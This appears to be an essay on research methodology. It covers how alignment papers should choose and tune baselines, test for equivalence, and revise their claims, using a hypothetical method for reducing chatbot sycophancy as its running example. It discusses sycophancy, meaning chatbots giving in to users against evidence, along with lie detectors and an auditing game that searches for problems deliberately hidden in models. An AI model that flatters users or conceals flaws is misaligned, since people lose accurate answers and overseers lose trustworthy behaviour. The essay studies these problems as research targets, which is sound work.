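### Match the resources, then let somebody else improve the rival

The table shows a list the team could defend. Every rival that needs tuning gets 20 tries, the same number as the new method.

| Rival | Where it acts | What it receives |
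|---|---|---|
| Untreated chatbot | Nowhere | One run |
| Contradicting every user | Reply | One run |
| Careful prompt | Prompt | 20 drafts of several kinds |
| Most common of eight replies | Choice of reply | Eight times the cost per reply, reported separately |
| Steering, including "doubt" directions | Activations | 20 combinations of layer and strength |
| Plain SFT, with and without the best prompt | Weights | The same 10,000 conversations, 20 settings |
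| DPO | Weights | Pairs made from the same conversations, 20 settings |
| Consistency training | Weights | The same questions, 20 settings |
| Five-part reward | Weights | Left out because of its cost, with a disclosure |

Giving a baseline the same information as the new method takes some thought when the two learn from different kinds of data. Irpan and colleagues did this well for DPO by using the model's answer to a plain question as the preferred answer, and its answer to the same question with the user's opinion added as the rejected one. DPO therefore learned from the same prompts as consistency training and needed no outside labels.

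The mix of training examples also matters. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, and the model improved at both on three of their four datasets. A DPO baseline trained only to resist pressure would be needlessly easy to beat at accepting evidence.

Sometimes a researcher cannot match the baseline to the new method in every respect. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a method that needs no labelled answers but uses considerably more computation than the three earlier methods it is compared with. The team behind such a method can run one comparison at equal computation and another with each method used normally, since the first alone would hide the method's purpose and the second alone would hide the extra computation. Eimer and colleagues suggest comparing an automatic tuner with random search at two, four or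 ten times the resources. The sycophancy team could similarly measure how much more data or tuning plain SFT needs to catch up.

Trying twenty settings helps little if all of them are far from the best ones. Eimer and colleagues advise researchers to include the existing defaults in the search and to make the range wide enough to contain the best settings. They also want researchers to scrutinize prompts about as closely as other settings.

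The team makes all these choices on validation conversations, using a rule based on both measures. Irpan and colleagues ranked their settings by a harmonic mean that combined sycophancy with accuracy on ordinary questions. A chatbot that resists pressure 90% of the time but accepts good evidence only 30% of the time has a harmonic mean of 45%. One with rates of 70% and 65% has a harmonic mean of about 67%, so this rule would choose the more balanced chatbot.

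Before the final test, the team should give the strongest rival methods to an advocate, someone who wants them to win. An inventor of the rival method is the best choice, but a sceptical colleague will do. The advocate might get two days and full access to the validation results, but no access to the test. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018) explain in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences* that researchers rarely look for bugs in a competing method as hard as they do in their own, and an advocate has the opposite bias.

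The team then runs the final test once, with every method facing the same conversations. Suppose there are 2,000. The new method holds firm in 120 where the rival gives in, and the rival holds firm in 80 where the new method gives in. The new method leads by 40 conversations, or 2 points, and the standard error of that lead is

√(120 + 80 − 40²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.7 points

If the team had tested each method on a different set of 2,000 conversations, the standard error would have been about 1.4 points, and a 2-point lead could easily have been luck. The calculation doesn't include variation between training runs, so the team also needs to train each leading method several times.

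*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) includes another useful control, "sham" DPO, which uses the same prompts and number of updates as real DPO but randomly shuffles which answer is preferred. If sham training changes the score as much as real training, the content of the preferences wasn't responsible. The sycophancy team can run a similar control by shuffling the information its extra training term uses.

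It should also write down in advance which results would sink which claims.

| Possible claim | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| The method reduces sycophancy | The untreated or sham-trained chatbot does as well |
| It beats existing methods for this developer | Any rival or combination at the same cost per reply does better |
| The extra training term causes the gain | Plain SFT with equal data and tuning does as well |
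| The chatbot still listens to evidence | It corrects its own mistakes less often than before |
| The chatbot stays warm | It acknowledges users' feelings less often than before |
| The gain carries over to new situations | It disappears on a test from another team |

In the earlier example, the prompt's higher score defeats the second claim.

### What medicine's rule gets right

A drug that beats a sugar pill may still be worse than the drug patients already take. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main statement of ethical principles for research on people, requires researchers to test a new treatment against the "best proven intervention(s)". They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. They may also use a placebo or a weaker treatment for compelling scientific reasons, provided the patients who miss out on the best treatment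 face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

A suitable baseline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, however. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined company-funded trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two doctors rated 30 abstracts without knowing which drug was which or who had paid. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 27 of them. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

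All of these trials compared against a real drug, but often at a questionable dose. Several capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Others allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone, even though studies had found that doses above 8 mg increased side effects without making the drug more effective. A bad learning rate similarly puts a baseline training method at a disadvantage. Heres and colleagues suggest that a sponsor ask the competitor how to dose its drug, which would give the competitor a role like the advocate's.

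They also caution that nobody had proved that these choices caused the results. Later work suggests that dosing is at most part of the explanation. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials of the same drugs and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial. The trials' observable characteristics didn't explain the difference, but publication bias was important. An advocate can't fix publication bias. If the sycophancy team tries its method on five chatbots and reports only the two where it won, the paper can mislead even if its baselines are perfectly tuned. The team has to commit to reporting all five before it sees the results.

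Although the trials contradicted each other, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* still found differences between the drugs. It pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. Pooling many biased comparisons can still be informative if they don't all favour the same side.

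Medical trials sometimes have to go without a placebo group because sick patients who get a placebo may be harmed. Leaving a test chatbot untreated harms no patient, so an alignment team can test its method against the untreated model, a sham treatment and the best rival method in the same experiment.

The word "proven" in the medical rule could also let the team avoid a real comparison. Pulipaka and colleagues write that no fix for sycophancy at the training stage is yet established. If the team read the rule literally and considered only training methods, it could claim that no proven treatment exists and compare its method with nothing. The strongest honest baseline is a stricter standard because it includes whatever a competent user could get to work, even if nobody has proved that it works in general.

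Settings also transfer less well between models than drug doses do between patients. A manufacturer can recommend a dose range that suits most patients, but in *SWAY* the same instruction pushed different models in opposite directions. A rival method's published settings are therefore only a starting point.

### Can institutions do this better than authors?

Boulesteix and Eugster doubt that a paper introducing a method can also judge it fairly. They point out that over twelve years, hundreds of authors had proposed new ways to classify patients from gene-activity data, and almost all claimed to beat the existing methods. They call for neutral comparison studies, which must meet three conditions: the comparison is the main point of the article, the authors are reasonably neutral, and they choose the methods, data and measures rationally.

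Researchers running a neutral comparison still need expertise in the methods they compare. Boulesteix and Eugster give the example of a statistician who has used several of the methods in consulting, as opposed to someone who published one of them six months ago. AxBench, which compares steering methods, wouldn't fully qualify as neutral because Wu and colleagues introduced their own method in it.

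Neutral studies would also give researchers a way to publish failed ideas, since a large comparison can include a disappointing method that no journal would publish alone. But Boulesteix and Eugster admit that such studies often use too few datasets, and that two good studies can disagree. Alignment also moves so fast that a neutral study may lack the best competing method by the time it comes out.

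Shared benchmarks stay useful longer because anyone can test a new method on them. Pulipaka and colleagues kept their 500 scenarios fixed and released the simulated user and the automated judge, so new chatbots can be tested the same way as old ones. Rerunning the same model still changed its sycophancy rate by 3 to 5 points, so a two-point lead on this benchmark would be weak evidence that one method is better.

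A shared test can also favor one side. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned their balanced prompt by hand against the rubric that scored it, and they present the result only as a reference point. The sycophancy team shouldn't have to beat that prompt's score unless its method had the same access to the rubric. Having an advocate rewrite the prompt using separate conversations would be fairer. The benchmark may also miss stubbornness, since no model broke the rule about updating on evidence in any of the 16 main runs. The team would still need a test like Ma and colleagues'.

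Guidelines and checklists take less effort than either. The *REFORMS checklist template* by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues has 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. Researchers report which settings they tried and how they chose the final ones, and justify why their baselines are appropriate and properly tuned. They can leave an item blank if they explain why. Reviewers then have something definite to ask for, but a team could answer the baseline question with "we used the published defaults" and change nothing, though the number of tries per method is harder to fudge.

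There is little evidence that any of this changes practice. Audits in 2025 still found weak baselines after years of similar advice, but we don't know how many there would have been without it. The most relevant evidence comes from medicine, where Oostrom concludes that registering trials in advance may reduce sponsorship bias. Machine learning researchers could gather their own evidence with fairly little effort by repeating Dodge and colleagues' count of papers that report their number of tuning trials, before and after a conference adopts a checklist.

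### Objections to demanding strong baselines

A paper needs the strongest honest baseline to claim that its method beats existing ones, but a paper on a young idea doesn't have to make that claim. This distinction matters because many researchers reasonably worry that the standard would kill ideas before they mature. A method that scores 60 in its first version might reach 85 after two years of work, but the prompt already scores 75. Eimer and colleagues separate exploratory research, which looks for promising questions, from confirmatory research, which tests a definite hypothesis. An exploratory paper can show that a new training term has an effect by comparing it with the untreated model, the sham and plain SFT. It should still report that a prompt scores 75, so that readers know how far the idea has to go. Some ideas will lose support because of that number, including a few that would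 have worked. But without it, other people would spend months on methods without knowing that they are worse than a prompt.

Tuning several baselines takes less compute than it might seem, at least for small models. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, four DPO runs, including the sham ones, took about 3 processor-hours in a project that used a few hundred. If each of the sycophancy team's training runs takes an hour, trying 20 settings each for SFT, DPO and consistency training would take 60 hours. Prompts and steering need no fine-tuning.

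The team can also save money by running the cheap rivals first. If the prompt clearly wins, the claim to beat existing methods fails, and the team doesn't need to pay to run the other rivals. The objection is much stronger for large-scale reinforcement learning, where a single run of the rival might cost more than the whole project. The team then has to limit its claim to methods below a stated cost.

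If a company keeps the best rival secret, its place in the baseline depends on whether the paper's readers need a method or a finished product. Anyone with access can test a closed model from outside, as Pulipaka and colleagues did with GPT-6 Astra, and can try prompts on it. They can't find out which part of its training made it resist pressure, or apply that training to another model. Developers of open chatbots can't use a secret method, so it doesn't belong in the baseline of a paper written for them. A paper for people choosing a chatbot subscription should include closed models, with the version and test date, because those readers only care about the finished product.

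### When to stop looking

The last objection is that there's always another rival to try. That's true, but a competent user also stops looking at some point. The team can set a date and a budget in advance, and stop when all of these hold:

- Every point of intervention open to the intended user has at least one tuned rival, or a written reason why it has none.
- A search under several names for the job, and through the papers citing the main benchmarks, has turned up no untested method that looks likely to beat the current best.
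- The advocate has used the agreed time, and the second half of it brought no improvement larger than the noise.

If the list is still too long, Boulesteix and Eugster suggest criteria such as including only methods that at least three studies have used in practice. That works for trimming obscure variants, but it's a bad reason to leave out a two-month-old method that the team already knows is strong.

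If the team leaves out a serious rival, it should name the rival, explain why it was left out, report its best published result and the conditions behind that result, and state which claim is now untested. In the example, the missing rival is the five-part reward. Mohsin and colleagues report that it reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points on a test the models hadn't been trained for. That figure comes from different models and a different test, so it can't be compared directly with the team's scores. But it is large enough that a team with a two-point lead over everything it tested shouldn't write "best existing method" in its abstract without saying that it didn't test the five-part reward.

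## What should authors claim when an existing method already reaches the result?

Suppose the sycophancy team finds that an existing method works about as well as its own. The chatbot holds firm on 82% of test prompts when trained with the new method, and on 80% when trained with plain SFT and given a careful prompt. The team had planned to write that its method "substantially reduces sycophancy". That's true, since the untreated chatbot holds firm on only 50%, but readers would take it as a reason to switch to the new method.

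The team can still publish a good paper. According to the *Acceptance Criteria* of TMLR, a machine learning journal, authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by running more experiments or claiming less. How much less they should claim depends on how the two methods compare. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | An abstract could say | It couldn't say |
|---|---|---|
| Better | "Our method held firm on 86% of prompts, against 80% for SFT with a careful prompt (95% interval for the difference: 4 to 8 points)." | "Our method outperforms all existing approaches to sycophancy." |
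| Equal but cheaper | "With a tenth of the training data, our method lost at most three points to SFT with a careful prompt, a margin we fixed in advance." | "Our method improves on SFT at a tenth of the cost." |
| Equal, but fails on different cases | "Our lie detector and an existing one each caught 80% of lies. Together they caught 90% with no more false alarms, while two copies of the existing one caught 83%." | "Our detector complements existing ones because it catches lies they miss." |
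| Equal and no more | "Replacing the prompt with our training term changed the score by less than three points in either direction." | "Our method achieves strong results, competitive with the state of the art." |
| Worse but explanatory | "Removing one direction from the activations halved sycophancy, which suggests that the model uses it when it gives in. A prompt reduced sycophancy more." | "We present an effective, interpretable treatment for sycophancy." |

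Some of the sentences in the last column mislead readers into expecting more than the experiments showed, even though the sentences aren't strictly false. "Competitive", for instance, is so vague that hardly any result could contradict it. In the last row, the prompt's better result has to be in the abstract because many people read nothing else.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

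Teams often call two methods "on par" because a significance test found no difference between them. Such a test measures how surprising the data would be if the methods were equal, and a small experiment rarely produces surprising data. With ten prompts per method, a score of 80% for SFT with a careful prompt isn't significantly different from 50% for no treatment, so by this reasoning the two would be on par.

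To show that two methods are close, researchers must first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, defines three claims this way in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The examples below use a margin of three points, and a positive difference favours the new method.

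| Claim | Where the whole interval must lie | Interval from −2.9 to +6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority: the new method is better | Above 0 | Not shown |
| Non-inferiority: it isn't worse by more than the margin | Above −3 | Shown, narrowly |
| Equivalence: neither method is better by more than the margin | Between −3 and +3 | Not shown |

The interval in the last column is the one the team gets if it tests each method on its own 500 prompts. The standard error of the difference is

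√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the two-point lead. If the new method had failed on just one more prompt, the lower end would have been about −3.1 and the team couldn't have claimed non-inferiority. The abstract should therefore give the interval as well as the verdict.

If the lead stayed at two points, about 3,000 prompts per method would be enough to show superiority. With about 12,000, the interval would run from 1 to 3, and the new method would be both superior and equivalent, meaning that it is better by an amount too small to matter. Axelsson (2025) makes the same point about treatments that are statistically different but similar in practice in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*.

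Testing both methods on the same prompts also helps, as in the earlier example with 2,000 conversations. If, out of 500 shared prompts, only the new method is right on 30 and only the old one is right on 20, the interval shrinks to between −0.8 and +4.8, so non-inferiority is no longer borderline. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many questions are needed to show that a compressed model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory, is equivalent to the original. Giving both models the same questions cut the number needed by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7, depending on the test.

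None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs, which can be the larger problem. Knopov compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, and found average AUCs within 0.006 of each other. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 still failed to show that they were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai (2026) later calculated in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that the test had only about a 3% chance of succeeding, given how much the runs varied. For an 80% chance, the experiment would have needed about twelve runs per method, even if the two methods were exactly equal. More test images couldn't have replaced the extra runs, because they don't reduce the variation between training runs.

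(Knopov and Shvai use a 90% interval for equivalence, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the sycophancy example that interval runs from −2.1 to +6.1, so the verdicts are the same.)

Claims of near-equality rarely meet these standards in the one area where somebody has checked. Singh audited 16 claims that compression had left a language model practically unchanged. None stated a margin in advance, and five lacked the information needed to assess their numbers. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 claims about compression don't show how well alignment papers meet the same standards.

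### Fix the margin before seeing the result

A three-point margin means little if the team chose it after seeing that the interval ended at −2.9. The EMA strongly discourages choosing margins afterwards, and rarely accepts a trial that failed to show superiority and then switched to claiming non-inferiority. The team can plan from the start to test both superiority and non-inferiority. If it planned to test only superiority, it should report that it didn't find superiority, give the interval, and let readers apply their own margins.

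Choosing the size of the margin takes judgment. Axelsson describes a widespread guideline in medicine that allows a loss of no more than half the lower end of the 95% interval for the old treatment's advantage over a placebo. SFT with the prompt beats the untreated chatbot by 30 points, with an interval from about 24 to 36 if each had 500 prompts, so the guideline would allow a loss of 12 points. That would ensure the new method beats doing nothing, but hardly any developer would call a chatbot "as good" if it gives in on 12 more prompts out of every hundred. The EMA similarly says that a large loss doesn't become acceptable just because the old drug has a large effect.

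Should a method that uses fewer resources get a wider margin? Axelsson suggests that researchers consider a new treatment's advantages when deciding how much loss to accept. The EMA doesn't allow a wider margin for undemonstrated advantages, and prefers to test the loss and the advantage separately, then weigh them. The EMA's approach seems better for alignment papers, because some developers would accept a three-point loss to use 90% less data and others wouldn't accept a one-point loss.

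Authors should also measure the saving itself. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives an example in which a system's delay changes by between −1.1% and +1.4% while its computation falls by between 36% and 44%. These ranges show that the delay hardly changed and that the saving is real. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends non-inferiority tests when a candidate model is simpler, cheaper or easier to interpret than the model it might replace.

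An insensitive test makes different methods look alike. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) points out that a trial that can't tell a good treatment from a useless one will probably fail to show superiority, but may well show non-inferiority. Suppose the sycophancy test is so easy that the untreated chatbot already scores 81%. The new method, at 82%, might then appear equivalent to the old one, at 80%, but so would the untreated chatbot. The team can rule this out by including the untreated chatbot in the same experiment. In the original example it scores 50%, so the test can clearly detect a difference.

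A team that barely tunes the existing method, even out of carelessness, can easily show that its own method isn't worse. A claim of non-inferiority therefore depends on a strong baseline at least as much as a claim of superiority does.

### How a series of near-equal methods can get worse

Suppose method A scores 80 and a cheaper method, B, scores 78. A team correctly shows that B is non-inferior to A at a three-point margin. Another team then shows that C, which scores 76, is non-inferior to B at the same margin. After five such steps, the newest method scores 70, ten points below A, although none of the five papers made a false claim.

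Performance can decline over time if each new method is accepted despite being slightly worse than its baseline and then becomes the next baseline. Medical researchers call this biocreep, and Axelsson lists it among the main risks of non-inferiority trials. Larger experiments don't prevent it, because a method that is two points worse is within a three-point margin, and a larger experiment is more likely to confirm that.

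Biocreep isn't inevitable, since some new methods may be slightly better than the ones before them. But alignment researchers could easily miss biocreep when it happens. Each new generation of chatbots makes old scores hard to compare with new ones, so a team has a good excuse to rerun only the latest existing method.

The remedy is to keep comparing new methods with the original one. *A victim of its own progress* (2026), on trials of drugs that prevent migraine, recommends basing margins partly on the placebo-controlled trials of the original reference drug, not just on the latest drug's results in a head-to-head trial. An alignment team can make the comparison more directly by running A again on the current chatbot. If every new method has to stay within three points of A, then C, which scores 76, doesn't qualify.

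### When equal methods fail on different cases

Two methods with the same score may get different cases right. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

A new method that only matches an existing one can still be worth having if the two make different mistakes. When Smith and colleagues tested SAEs, they planned to count it as a good sign if an SAE came close to the baseline while being "non-trivially different" from it. Suppose two lie detectors each miss 20% of lies, and a company investigates whenever either raises an alarm. Together they miss only 4% of lies if their misses are independent (0.2 × 0.2), but still 20% if they always miss the same lies.

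Using two detectors together can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, the pair could flag up to 4%, so the fair comparison is with the old detector alone at a 4% false alarm rate.

Two methods can also fail on different questions by chance. Singh describes compressing the same model with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Their scores on a maths test were only 0.58 points apart, but on about 18% of the questions, one was right and the other wrong. However, each method calibrates the compression on a random sample of text, and in five of eight such comparisons, changing that sample reversed which method did better. Two runs of the same method might therefore also differ on many questions.

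A team that wants to claim its new detector is useful alongside an old one should compare that pair with two copies of the old detector, trained from different random starting points. If the two copies catch nearly as many lies as the pair, most of the benefit comes from having a second detector of any kind. Chatbots are harder to combine than detectors because someone has to choose between two replies without knowing which is right.

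### Restating the problem, as patent examiners do

Patent examiners have a well-developed procedure for this situation. An inventor claims an improvement, and then a search finds something closer to the invention than anything the inventor knew about. In *D. Inventive step*, a chapter on its case law, the European Patent Office (EPO) lists four stages:

1. Find the closest prior art, meaning the closest thing that was already public.
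2. Work out what the invention achieves compared with it.
3. Define the problem as how to achieve that.
4. Decide whether the solution would have been obvious to a skilled person who started from the closest prior art and faced that problem.

The problem in stage 3 may differ from the one in the application. The EPO's examination guidelines give the example of an inventor who promises an improved product but can show an improvement only over more distant prior art. The examiner then restates the problem less ambitiously, as providing an *alternative* product. The inventor can still get a patent if the alternative isn't obvious. An invention that has the same effect at lower cost can also qualify.

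The sycophancy team can revise its claim in the same way. It set out to reduce sycophancy more than existing methods do, but SFT with the careful prompt reaches a similar score, so the team has no evidence of an improvement. It can instead claim to offer another way of reducing sycophancy. If its method works without a prompt, the team could say that the method does about as well without taking up space in every conversation, but it would need to show that the space matters to someone.

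The EPO also forbids examiners to include part of the solution in the problem. For example, a problem stated as "how to reduce sycophancy by adding a term to the training objective" would exclude prompts by definition. A team does much the same if it finds that a prompt matches its method and responds by calling the method "the best training objective for reducing sycophancy". That claim may be true, but it's only useful to a developer who has a reason not to use a prompt.

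A patent applicant has to demonstrate the invention's advantages, as the European Patent Office (EPO) explains in *4. The technical problem*. In a 1988 case, *T 0197/86 (Photographic couplers)*, the EPO's board of appeal held that comparative tests must show that the effect comes from the feature that distinguishes the invention. The applicant may have to modify the old product so that it differs from the invention only in that feature, which an alignment researcher would call an ablation.

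The closest prior art isn't always the strongest baseline. Plain SFT is closest to the team's method, because the extra term is the only difference. The strongest rival is SFT plus a prompt, even though a prompt looks nothing like the team's invention. The team needs the comparison with plain SFT to claim that the extra term helps, and the comparison with SFT plus a prompt to claim that its method is the best.

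Legal novelty also differs from scientific novelty, which depends on whether people learn something. In patent law, an invention is new if nobody had made it public before. A careful replication may change what researchers believe even though it contains nothing to patent. An unobvious alternative that works exactly as well as the old method might earn a patent but teach researchers little. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, tells its reviewers that a paper can contribute new knowledge without state-of-the-art results. The team can therefore publish a method that only matches the existing one, but it has to say what readers learn from the match.

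### What the result is still evidence for

A rival also changes what the result shows about *why* the new method works. Suppose the team thinks its extra training term teaches the chatbot to separate what the user wants to hear from what the evidence supports. Call this explanation H. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the team's result favours H:

likelihood ratio = P(result if H is true) / P(result if H is false)

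Multiplying the odds of H before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose the team starts with a 20% chance that H is true, or odds of 1 to 4. It thinks the probability of a score of about 80 is 80% if H is true but only 10% if H is false, because it knows of no other method that has scored so high. The ratio is 8, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability of H rises to 67%.

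The team then learns that SFT with a careful prompt also scores about 80, although nobody designed it to teach that distinction. The score is evidently easier to reach than the team thought. If the team raises the probability of the result without H from 10% to 60%, the ratio falls from 8 to 1.33, and the probability of H ends up at 25%, barely above where it started. If the result were equally likely with or without H, the ratio would be 1 and the result would not be evidence for or against H.

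This argument depends on how the old method works. The prompt may also get the chatbot to separate wishes from evidence. If so, a high score may still be unlikely without that separation, and the team's result would be weakened less.

The team can recover some of the lost support for H with an experiment whose outcome depends on whether H is true. If it is, shuffling the information that the extra term uses should remove the gain. Suppose this outcome has a probability of 90% if H is true and 30% if it's false. Observing it would multiply the odds of H by 3, raising its probability from 25% to 50%.

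Some conclusions still hold when an existing method works as well or better. If nobody had known that altering activations could reduce sycophancy, a single success proves that it can, even if a prompt works better. Evidence about mechanism also holds if it never depended on the score, so an experiment that identifies which activations make a chatbot give in is still informative.

An existing method that reaches the same result can strengthen the finding. Suppose an SAE indicates that a model has a hidden flaw, and a simple text search of the training data then points to the same flaw. If each method would flag the flaw with a probability of 80% when it exists and 10% when it doesn't, each result has a likelihood ratio of 8. Together they have a ratio of 64, provided that their errors are independent. The text search therefore gives us much more reason to believe that the model has the flaw,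 even though it weakens the case that the SAE was necessary.

### How one researcher revised his claims about SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in several projects, made a revision of this kind in public. It came in an exchange with Neel Nanda and others about Google DeepMind's negative results, which Marks copied into a comment under the DeepMind post. Marks listed three tasks where SAEs had initially looked like the best tool and simpler baselines then did well:

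- **An auditing game.** In this kind of exercise, investigators try to discover a problem that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. Semantic search, which finds text by its meaning instead of its exact words, proved to be a good baseline. Marks cited his own team's 2025 paper on the game for this.
- **Finding misleading patterns in datasets.** Linear probes found them too, as Kantamneni and colleagues had shown.
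- **Removing gender from a classifier.** Marks and colleagues had used SAE features in a technique called SHIFT to stop a classifier of short biographies from relying on gender. Simply deleting gendered words from the text also did well.

Marks drew two lessons from such baselines. The first is that the task was less impressive than it had seemed, so success at it is weaker evidence that SAEs in particular are useful. The second is that tasks where interpretability beats other approaches are rarer than he had thought, which makes interpretability as a whole less important. The weight of each lesson depends on the baseline. Semantic search doesn't look inside the model, so Marks put almost all the weight on the second lesson. A linear probe is arguably an interpretability method itself, in which case its success mostly moves credit from SAEs to probes. Later in the exchange, he took the stricter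 view that a probe used only as a classifier shouldn't count as interpretability.

Marks became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he still argued for trying it. Someone might know that a classifier relies on gender but have no labelled data that separates gender from profession. Marks argued that a person who understands the model's features can still remove the ones related to gender, and that almost no other technique could work under those conditions.

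That argument is reasonable, but the biographies are a poor example of it. Deleting gendered words doesn't require labelled data either, so a much simpler technique worked under the same conditions. SHIFT would have an advantage if no list of words could capture the unwanted cue, such as a style of writing. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, because people could put the same effort into creating the missing data. A test on a subtler cue, with creating the missing data as one of the baselines, would address both objections.

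### When the rival appears after publication

What authors should do depends partly on whether the better method already existed when they made their claim. If the sycophancy team wrote "best existing method" but had missed a better one from the year before, the claim was false when published, and the team should correct the abstract even if it had searched carefully. If somebody invents the better method a year later, the original claim was true and can stay, as long as readers can see when the team made it. But the team shouldn't repeat the claim in talks or funding applications once it learns of the better method.

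A later experiment can cast doubt on an earlier paper's explanation without changing its results. Chatbots in 2023 did improve after AI feedback, but Sharma and colleagues later found that SFT on GPT-4's answers did just as well. This made the usual explanation for the improvement doubtful, even in the earlier papers.

Sometimes two teams reach the same idea at once. In July 2026, Singh discovered that another team had posted a closely related method for comparing compressed models two days before Singh froze the study plan. In the paper, Singh names that work, treats it as independent support for the idea, doesn't claim to have come first, and explains what the new study adds, mainly the test with a stated margin and the calculation of how many questions a test needs.

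Authors can't be expected to keep testing their method against new rivals for years, but they can make it easy for others to do so by releasing the prompts, the result for each prompt, and the trained model. A later team can then run a paired comparison, which needs far fewer prompts than an unpaired one, without rebuilding the old method. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with per-prompt results for the tasks it relied on.

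Authors who revise a claim should put the revision where people will see it. When Kantamneni and Engels revised their early findings about SAE probes, they wrote in the post's opening summary that their results were "now substantially more negative". They still thought it reasonable to work on better SAEs, since many scientific advances take years to prove useful, but said that this was different from believing that current SAEs are great.

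The sycophancy team could do the same in a short note at the top of its paper and code page: "SFT with a careful prompt scores 80% on our test, against 82% for our method, and we can't tell which is better. Developers who can change the prompt should try the SFT baseline first. Our ablation results haven't changed."
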